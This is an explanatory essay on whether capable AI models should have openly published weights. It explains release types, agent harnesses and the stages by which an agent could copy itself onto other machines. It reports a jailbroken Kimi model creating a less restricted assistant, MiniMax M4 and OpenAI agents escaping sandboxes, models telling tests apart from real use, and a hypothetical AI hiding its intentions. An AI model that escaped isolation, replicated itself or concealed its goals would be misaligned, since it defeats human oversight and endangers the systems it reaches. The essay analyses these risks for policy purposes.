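# Should capable AI be open and freely copied, and what if AI agents spread beyond control?

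## What open models, agents and self-copying AI are

A modern AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stored as a very large file of numbers with a little software for using them. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish the file so that anyone can download the model, change it and run it. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how far publication should go, and the question matters more now that published models are within months of the best unpublished ones. AI agents are models connected to tools so that they can carry out long tasks by themselves. Some researchers fear that capable agents will copy themselves, on their own or at people's direction, onto so many machines that nobody can stop them.

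### Weights

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected processing units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between units. A training program feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Training uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the weights store the result of the training.

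Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, costs much less than training it. The software turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights in each layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the input and repeats the process. The developer doesn't need to be involved. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* lists three parts of a model: the architecture (the plan of the layers), the parameters, which include the weights, and the code for inference. For published models, the plan and the code are usually public and always small, so the weights are the only part an outsider could not supply, and anyone who has the weights file can run the model. A stolen copy would work as well as a licensed one, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a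 model's weights as of December 2025.

The holder still needs hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when rounded to half a byte each, with some loss of accuracy. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives both sizes and all but rules out running the model on one machine with consumer graphics cards. The model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at each step, which reduces calculation but not storage. A well-funded hobbyist could run some other open models. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Whether a person or an AI does the copying, a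 large model can spread only where there are enough machines to hold it.

### From closed service to open-source AI

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven degrees of sharing, which fall into three broad groups. The degrees range from keeping a model entirely private to publishing it with all its data and code.

| Form of release | What outsiders receive | What they can do | What the developer keeps | Examples |
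|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Access through an app or a programming interface | Send requests; sometimes fine-tune (train further) on the developer's servers | Full control: it can monitor, refuse, ban, repair and withdraw | Claude, GPT-5 |
| Open-weight model | The weights, usually with code to run them | Run the model privately, fine-tune it, remove its safeguards, pass on copies | Licence terms, but no technical control | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |
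| Open-source AI | Weights, training code and information about the training data | All of the above, and also study how the developer made the model and build a similar one | At most, a condition that altered versions carry the same terms | OLMo, Pythia |

Users of a closed model depend on its provider. When Anthropic retired two Claude models, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* in the newsletter AI Central. People who hold a model's weights don't depend on a provider in this way, and they can adapt the model to a specialized field in hours on a single high-end chip. They can also use fine-tuning to remove the refusals that the developer trained in. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University,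 compares an open model to a helper you take home, whereas a company controls your dealings with a closed one.

Nobody can undo a release. Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, can delete a file, which hinders casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere. Licences bind only those who respect them or whom a court can reach. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro permits use, alteration and redistribution, but a company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year must sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Such a term may well work against a large business with a legal department, but licence terms are much weaker against misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025)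 cites the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

People often call any model they can download "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. The final version, as summarised by InfoQ (2024), requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must publish the parameters, the full training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, but they must describe them. Few prominent models meet this definition. OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open-source network, lists Pythia and OLMo as examples that do and Llama and Mixtral as examples that do not. None of the sixteen notable open releases in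 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the required account of the data. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is released under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, but its training data remain undisclosed.

The missing data matter a good deal to anyone auditing a model for bias or trying to reproduce it, but much less for misuse or self-copying, because a person or program needs only the weights to run or alter the model.

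### Agents and harnesses

A model on its own only turns input into output. To make it act, a developer wraps it in a harness, which Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser and a file for notes. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the next input and calls the model again. This loop continues until the output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit. The model and harness together make an agent. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan, adapt during multi-step tasks and act on its environment, with little to no human oversight.

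A harness is ordinary software, far smaller than the weights and often free. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, it also released tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. An agent built on a closed model could easily copy its harness to a new machine, but the copy would still have to send requests to the developer's service, and the developer could cut it off. An agent built on an open-weight model could also copy the weights, or download them from a public site, so its copy would not depend on any provider.

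### How AI spreads

So far, people have done nearly all the copying of AI models. Somebody downloads a released model, fine-tunes it and posts the variant, and others download that. Each running copy has an owner, who pays for the hardware and can switch the copy off.

A person can also launch a program that spreads by itself. Computer worms have done this since the 1980s. A worm exploits a flaw in one machine, installs itself there and searches for another machine to infect. A conventional worm repeats the steps its author wrote and can't infect machines where those steps fail, whereas an AI worm uses a model to choose steps that suit each machine. The person who releases a worm may be unable to stop it. In 1988, the American student Robert Morris released one of the first internet worms, and it spread far faster than he had intended.

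Finally, an agent might copy itself without being told to, perhaps because more copies would help with its task or keep it running after a shutdown. Reports of AI "creating" other AI often describe something much more limited than self-copying. Mindgard, a security company, persuaded Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 to ignore its safeguards, and the model then set up a second assistant with even fewer restrictions. A Mindgard researcher said that a jailbroken agent could in theory create a swarm of others. But in the test as CBS News describes it, no model moved to another machine, which is most of the technical difficulty in self-copying.

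Self-replication in the strict sense means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model, on another machine. The agent must find a machine with enough memory and processing power, and gain access by renting it, using login details or breaking in. It must then transfer the weights, install the software and start a harness to get inference running there. Finally, the copy needs a goal and the means to look for another machine to replicate onto.

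A failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the chance of completing the sequence is the product of the chances at each stage. An agent with an 80% chance at each of the four stages would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The size of the model is also an obstacle. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the compressed weights of K3.1 Pro would take about three hours to transfer and the full file more than twelve, and somebody might notice the traffic in that time. Researchers use the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a more demanding ability, in which the agent also acquires money or computing power and works around obstacles without human help. Only an agent with something like that ability could become an uncontrolled agent, one that keeps running although no person or organisation directs it or can stop it.

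An experimenter can test whether an agent is capable of replicating by instructing it to copy itself. Testing its propensity to replicate, meaning whether it tries to unprompted, requires giving it some other task and watching whether it starts copying itself. A low propensity suggests that an agent is unlikely to spread on its own initiative, but it offers no protection against a person who orders the agent to spread. If the model is open, anyone with the weights can also change its propensity by fine-tuning, so the measurement holds only for the version that the developer released. A model that behaves well in tests may also behave differently elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use.

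### The supply of open models

The argument over release goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It published larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its Llama model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone posted them publicly, and in July Meta released Llama 2 for general and commercial use. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests. OpenAI followed in August with the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

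Chinese developers have led since then. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, came out in mid-2026 and ranked first among open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. It scored 51, and the best closed model in the comparison scored 56, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that July and published its weights soon after. K3 came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, but its cyber capabilities were far behind theirs in an independent British test, according to The Decoder. K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further training, followed in November.

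Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far an open model trails closed ones by counting the days, up to a given date, since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, whose weights had come out two days earlier, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be wider, since laboratories may reach a score in private well before they release a model. A general index can also hide a larger gap in a single field, such as K3's in cyber.

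The Shanghai company MiniMax has unveiled M4, an AI model whose weights it hopes to publish within weeks, after safety reviews. MiniMax says that during development M4 exploited several software flaws in sequence, escaped the isolated environment meant to contain it and attacked the company's infrastructure (Mediasat, *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia*, 2026). The company says it has reduced some of these abilities in the public version.

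A case like M4 raises two questions. The first is whether governments and companies should encourage the release of capable models. More than 70 firms, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, in effect argued that they should when they urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights. The second is whether AI could spread beyond recall. In one sense any popular open model already has, because nobody can recall every copy of its files. But a model file does nothing until it is run, which takes a machine, electricity and someone or something to pay for both. People still dispute whether agents could secure these for themselves and keep multiplying with nobody able to switch them all off.

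## The case for spreading AI freely

Most of the arguments for open AI began as arguments about software. In 1983 the American programmer Richard Stallman started a campaign for free software, by which he meant programs that anyone may run, study, change and pass on. The Open Source Initiative's freedoms for AI follow his closely. Stallman argued on moral grounds that people who can't change the programs they depend on are at the mercy of those who can. Programmers later added a practical reason, known as Linus's law after the founder of the open operating system Linux: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If enough people read a program, somebody will notice each error and somebody will see how to fix it.

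Supporters of open AI still give both reasons and have added others. The arguments are largely independent. Someone may expect open models to lower prices, for example, without believing they would keep a government or company from dominating everyone else.

### Power in few hands

The argument about power starts from the belief that AI may become extremely powerful, which many of its opponents share. If it does, whoever controls the best systems could dominate everyone else, so it matters how many people have them.

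OpenAI's founders took this view when they launched it as a non-profit in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The company's site now uses that wording, and the Kurzweil Library's launch-day report, *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), quotes it too. But Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced a press release of the same date in which the sentence ends "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also has that version. The word "safely" would let a developer hold back any model it considered dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Despite the company's name, the founders also made no commitment to release trained models. They said they would encourage researchers to publish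 papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents.

Goertzel and Pitt had made a fuller version of the argument in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Goertzel and Pitt were building their own open-source AGI project, OpenCog, so they weren't neutral. They distrusted "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, even well-intentioned ones. They also doubted that secrecy would keep AGI away from bad people. Someone might subvert the group's leaders, an outsider might seize the project by force, or a member might defect for money, for power or after a quarrel.

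Goertzel and Pitt admitted that terrorists could use an open project to build something destructive. They were somewhat reassured that terrorist groups had made little use of dangerous knowledge that was already public, apparently because such groups rarely attract people who can turn it into working technology. This is less reassuring now that a capable model can supply some of the missing skill. They preferred openness on intuition, and said that nobody could rigorously weigh the risks of open development against those of closed development.

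By 2023 some executives and legislators were proposing that developers of advanced AI should need a licence. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, a group that teaches people to build AI, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance would concentrate power "in unsustainable ways" and might reverse what society gained from the Enlightenment. On this argument, a licensing system has to let somebody hold the full models, in practice a few large companies and the governments that supervise them. Everyone else gets only the service the licence holders choose to offer. The more powerful the models become, the greater the advantage of holding them, so a person who believes that AI will be extremely powerful has a reason to fear restriction as well as release.

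Howard called the balance between defending society and empowering it to defend itself "delicate", and he didn't claim that openness was safe. About six weeks earlier, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that, judging by history, the people who control a technology pose greater risks than the technology itself.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has put more weight on culture. He expects most people to get their information mainly through AI assistants, and he objects to a handful of companies deciding what those assistants tell everyone. With open models, people elsewhere could build assistants that suit their own languages and values.

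All of these writers assume that power is safer when more people hold it. This is plausible for power over information or prices, where rivals can offset one another, but less so for a capability that lets one person do great damage, because even many responsible holders may not be able to undo what a reckless one does.

### Inspection and mutual checks

Researchers who hold a model's weights can do things that a developer's online service rarely allows. They can record the activity inside the network and alter parts of it to see how the output changes. They can run as many tests as they can pay for without asking permission. They can return to exactly the same model a year later, whereas the developer of a closed model may change or retire it between experiments. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, then test what it can do without them.

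Linus's law applies to models only in part, however. An expert can read a program's source code line by line, but a large model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can yet predict from them what the model will do in every situation. Most developers of open models also withhold the training data. And while an open-source project can send its users a fix, the developer of an open model can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. Outside inspection therefore does more to improve later models and general knowledge of how models behave than to fix the models already in circulation.

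Goertzel and Pitt's other safety argument was that AI systems could correct one another. They drew on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had suggested that a population of agents with roughly equal power could be safer than a single dominant one. If one agent "starts to go 'off the rails'", the others can step in to correct it. Goertzel and Pitt compared this with Bitcoin and the file-sharing system BitTorrent, which have no central authority and keep working as long as most participants follow the rules.

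Goertzel and Pitt set demanding conditions. The agents need similar ethics and comparable power, and the scheme works better if they can inspect one another's reasoning. They also need time to react. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a community offers no protection against a member that suddenly becomes far more intelligent than the rest while its values change. They hoped that such a member would find it hard to seize the others' resources before the others responded.

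Today's open models meet these conditions poorly. Goertzel and Pitt favoured systems that store much of their knowledge in explicit, readable form, which neural networks don't. Copies of one model would also tend to share the same faults, so a thousand copies might be little better as a check than one. Companies can already use one closed model to monitor another. The argument therefore supports having several independent developers more than it supports publishing weights, although publication does let a new developer build on someone else's work.

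### The letter of July 2026

The broadest statement of the case came from industry. In mid-July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Washington officials began discussing action against Chinese AI. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, which represents more than 200 startups, wrote to two senior officials to oppose a ban. It warned that restrictions would weaken American startups and give the AI giants a monopoly, according to The Indian Express's *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later a group of much larger companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X.

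That day's version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s. The signatories then make four main claims.

The first argument is that open models save money. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model instead of training their own, and can use small, specialised models for routine work while paying for the most advanced ones only when a problem requires them.

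The second argument is about competition. When many organisations can adapt and sell the same model, developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and application builders all come under pressure on price and quality. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, a software company that signed, told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he thought the whole industry would welcome. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, expects an open model to become a common base for new software, as Linux did, and thinks American restrictions would only ensure that the base came from another country.

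Developers sell access to closed models partly to recover what they spent on training. If open models drive down the price of AI, investors may be less willing to fund the next generation. The signatories respond that government should expand access to computing and invest in shared datasets and tools. Chipmakers also have a reason to support open models, since every new user needs hardware.

The third claim is that open models make organisations more independent. Organisations that run their own models control their data, avoid being tied to one supplier and keep whatever improvements they make. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to take its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market, citing security concerns, according to Forlini. Customers lost access and had no say in the decision. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging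 Face's systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, the safeguards on commercial closed models blocked the work, so it used open models that it could run itself.

The signatories' last claim concerns safety. They acknowledge "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of weights once it has published them, and altered versions are hard to trace. But they think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also say that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

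The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and asked for narrow legal remedies against its unlawful use. A day earlier, a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an Anthropic model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

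The claims about cost and independence are the easiest to accept, since they follow almost directly from holding the weights. The claims about competition and safety are predictions, and the signatories offer no figures or studies to support them. The letter also does not commit any company to publishing a model.

### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Dell, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and two non-profits with roots in open-source software, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 by 2 August, including Amazon. Microsoft's copy of the letter from later that month, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026),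 has about 270 names, including SpaceX. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had endorsed the letter on the day it appeared. Anthropic never signed, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he opposes a ban.

Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, so it gains whenever another model becomes widely used. Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, which makes users of open models more valuable customers for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and would like them to be cheap. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because cheap open models compete with its own. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared government control over which models companies may release, having had to work closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

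Interests of this kind can explain why someone signed, but they don't show that a claim is false. The companies on the other side have interests too. Axios points out that widespread open models could reduce profits at OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepare to sell shares to the public. The case for open models is more persuasive where people with no commercial stake also make it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, did so later in the year. It thinks the greater risk at present is government favouring one kind of AI, which would harm innovation and liberty. Open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information, and give users an alternative if they dislike the choices built into a closed model's answers. Cato accepts that some users will prefer the security or convenience of a closed model. It cites a January 2026 study in which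 open models reached more than 90% of closed models' performance. It also uses the Hugging Face case as evidence for flexibility, but wrongly names Claude as the attacker.

### The hardware objection

Publishing a model's weights doesn't give anyone the computers to run them. If only large companies can afford the hardware, publication may spread power much less than its supporters hope.

The chips that run Kimi K3.1 Pro need to hold all of its weights in fast memory, and even when compressed these take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes, so the compressed weights alone fill 18 of them (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). The system also needs memory for the text it is working on, and H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is roughly three servers, with 24 chips. The uncompressed weights need 70 chips, or nine servers. Five newer chips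 with 288 gigabytes each would have just enough memory for the compressed weights.

The table shows the same calculation for other model sizes, at half a byte per parameter. It includes only the memory for the weights, so actual requirements are higher. The consumer card is a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Parameters | Size of weights | H100s needed | Consumer cards needed |
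|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small open model | 20 billion | 10 gigabytes | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 gigabytes | 5 | 16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | 18 | 59 |

The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models is about the size of the model in the first row. People can run it at home without an internet connection, and no company sees their questions or can withdraw the service. K3.1 Pro is impractical to run this way. Someone could in principle link 59 graphics cards, but the cards would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

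Supporters reply that people don't need to own the hardware. Masnick distinguishes small models, which run on a person's own computer, from large ones, which people can run on rented machines. If an H100 costs three dollars an hour to rent, 24 of them cost 72 dollars an hour, or about 630,000 dollars for a year of continuous use. Almost no individual could afford that, but it is far less than the hundreds of millions it costs to develop a leading model. If this hardware could serve a firm of 500 people, it would cost about 1,260 dollars per person a year. People who need less can use a hosting company, which spreads the cost over many customers and charges each for what they use. Amodei similarly said that open models without dangerous capabilities cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them".

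Customers who rent machines to run an open model give up some of the independence that open models offer. The owner of the machines may be able to see their data, can close their account, and has to obey its government. But customers who leave one host can take the same weights, with any fine-tuning of their own, to another, which customers of a closed model cannot do. Competition between hosts also limits what any of them can charge, although Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with the company first.

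So the reply works well against some kinds of power. Open weights protect people from a supplier that raises its prices, changes its product or cuts them off, even if they always rent. They do much less to reduce differences in scale. A company with 100,000 H100s could run more than 4,000 installations of K3.1 Pro at once, while a firm with 24 chips could run one. If military or economic strength comes to depend on how many capable agents a country or company can run, the owners of the largest data centres will keep their advantage no matter how many people have the weights.

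Open models also depend on the few organisations that can afford to train them. Users can keep a published model for as long as they like, but they can't make its developer publish the next one. Some years after its founding, OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars, much of it in computing, and created a company that could pay investors a limited return. OpenAI released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 and gpt-oss.

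## The case against releasing the most capable models

Few opponents of releasing the most capable models want to end open AI altogether. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026), a post on an AI safety forum, calls open-source software one of humanity's most important public goods and doesn't support regulating open AI today. Its concern is that open models will soon be able to help people make biological weapons, or will slip out of human control, and that nobody has a plan for either.

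### The premises

The argument for withholding a model's weights has six premises:

1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. People who hold the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can watch what they do with the model on their own machines.
4. A popular model has very many holders, and some will be reckless or malicious.
5. The model is capable enough for one such person to cause a disaster that everyone else can neither prevent nor repair.
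6. The benefits of release do not justify that risk.

If all six are true, the developer should keep the weights private.

Supporters of open models accept much of this. The signatories of the July 2026 letter conceded the loss of control, and nobody seriously claims that every user will be careful. Removing safeguards has also become much easier in recent months, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Supporters and critics disagree mainly about how dangerous the models are and how much good release does. Supporters also doubt that closed models are safer. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), for example, argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones.

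A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, which matters most when it is unsure how dangerous the model is. If it withholds the model, it can still publish it later. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline. According to Congressman Ted Lieu, the government had concluded that their guardrails could not prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. If the weights had been public, no order to the company could have withdrawn them. But the power to withdraw dangerous models can also be used on useful ones.

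A model can also become more capable after it is published. Meta published its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. In February 2025, researchers released about 1,000 worked examples for teaching existing models to reason at length before answering, which nobody could have used when testing Llama 3. Tests before release can therefore show only what people know how to get out of a model at the time. Still, delaying release means people go without the benefits in the meantime, and it achieves little if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model.

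The forum writer uses Anthropic's protections for Claude to show what release gives up. Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs, called classifiers, that block answers about biological weapons. It can also close the accounts of people who break its rules. All of this depends on Anthropic running the model, whereas someone who runs an open model at home can leave out the classifier and doesn't need an account. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits that "all models can be jailbroken", but the company has a chance of noticing a user who gets past its defences.

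Whether releasing a model is worth the risk depends partly on whether people can get the same benefits another way. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) considered other ways to pursue the same goals and concluded that for some highly capable models expected in the near future, the risks of release might outweigh the benefits. One alternative is for a developer to let outside researchers examine a model on the developer's own servers. This could work well for inspection if the developer doesn't choose only friendly researchers, but it wouldn't give users the independence that holding the weights does.

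### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that each of n people who hold a model has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. One holder avoids causing a disaster with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100,000 holders and a p of 1 in 100,000, the chance of a disaster is about 63%, even though each holder is almost certainly harmless. The table gives the results for other values of p with the same number of holders.

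| Yearly chance for each holder | At least one disaster in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured p, and a guess about something so rare could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two sceptics of AI catastrophe forecasts, urges readers to examine the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims about it. The formula shows why a tiny risk per person can be a large risk overall, but not how large the risk from a particular model is.

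The value of p depends mainly on what the model can do. It was effectively zero for GPT-2, which could do little more than write passable text. It may still be low for biological weapons, because attackers tend to be incompetent. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median death toll is zero among the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. If so, a small attack would come first and frighten governments into banning open models.

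But if a ban came after the first attack, other people would still have copies of the model the attackers used. The ban would stop only later releases, so Alexander's approach works if danger rises gradually from one model to the next. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack may not come in time to serve as a warning.

The formula also assumes that every holder has the same p. Suppose instead that 99,990 of them are harmless and the other ten each have a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster. The average p is still 1 in 100,000, and the chance of at least one disaster is 65%, almost the same as before. But all the risk comes from those ten people, so another 100,000 harmless holders would not increase it.

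The assumption that holders are independent matters more. They all have the same model and face the same defences, so if one of them can cause a disaster, others probably can too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model makes a disaster feasible, and that p is then 1 in 10,000 for everyone. Otherwise p is zero. The average p is unchanged, but the chance of at least one disaster falls from 63% to about 10%. The expected number of disasters is still one a year, because there would be about ten in the bad case, though there would be fewer if the first led to an effective response.

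Closed developers can fail too, so we need to compare the risk from open models with theirs. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that investigators found more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had exploited at least one previously unknown software flaw over several months in 2026 to escape the environments meant to isolate them. But if five companies kept equally capable models closed, each would need about an 18% chance per year of causing a disaster, or letting a user cause one, for their combined risk to reach 63%. Governments can also supervise five companies more easily than 100,000 strangers. However, a failure at a closed developer may involve its best model and an amount of computing power that few holders of an open model have.

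### The most optimistic developer decides

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one, and the animals went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the case to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the person with the most favourable view of it decides for all.

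The unilateralist's curse can arise even when everyone is unselfish and unbiased. In the mathematical model of the curse, each person wants to act only if the action would do good overall, and estimates its value with a random error. Suppose the true value of releasing an AI model is one standard deviation of these errors below zero. A single developer has a 16% chance of overestimating the value enough to think release is worthwhile. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. The average of their estimates would probably be close to the truth, but any one of them can release the AI model, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate.

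OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025 and concluded that they were no more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. DeepSeek and Alibaba may well have judged the risk correctly. But if OpenAI had decided that gpt-oss was too dangerous to publish, the public would still have had similarly capable models within a few weeks.

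Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position act less readily than their own judgement suggests. Developers could pool their evidence and decide together. If they can't, each could assume that it is the most optimistic and demand a wider margin of safety. In one version of the model, if only one developer can act, it should do so whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero. With two developers, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

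The same reasoning can count against restriction. If every party has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides for all, and too few good models are released. A rule requiring every major government to approve a release would have this fault. Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they tend to make the same errors, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. But they also compete for customers and prestige, which gives them reasons to publish that are unrelated to the common good.

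### The race to build advanced AI

Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), written within a week of OpenAI's launch, applies similar reasoning to the speed of AI research. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so "the most careless person in the world" sets the pace.

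Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had already replied in an interview that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander agreed that this made sense if AI improved slowly and people could control it. But he feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in perhaps a month, leaving no time for anyone's AI to restrain anyone else's. He also feared that nobody would know how to control such an AI, in which case it would hardly matter who owned it.

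Even Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, found some of this persuasive. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI.

Sutskever's mention of hardware points to a weakness in Alexander's story, since Dr. Amoral needs a supercomputer as well as the plans. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. Alexander has since changed his mind, partly for this reason. In his 2026 essay, he says he had pictured AI as a set of algorithms that would let anyone who obtained them become a leading developer. People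 who download today's models can use them, but can't easily build better ones. He is now neutral on open weights and would let their supporters try to show that defenders can cope. He makes an exception for the risk that a superintelligent AI takes over, because he thinks such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, so it would be foolish to wait for a warning.

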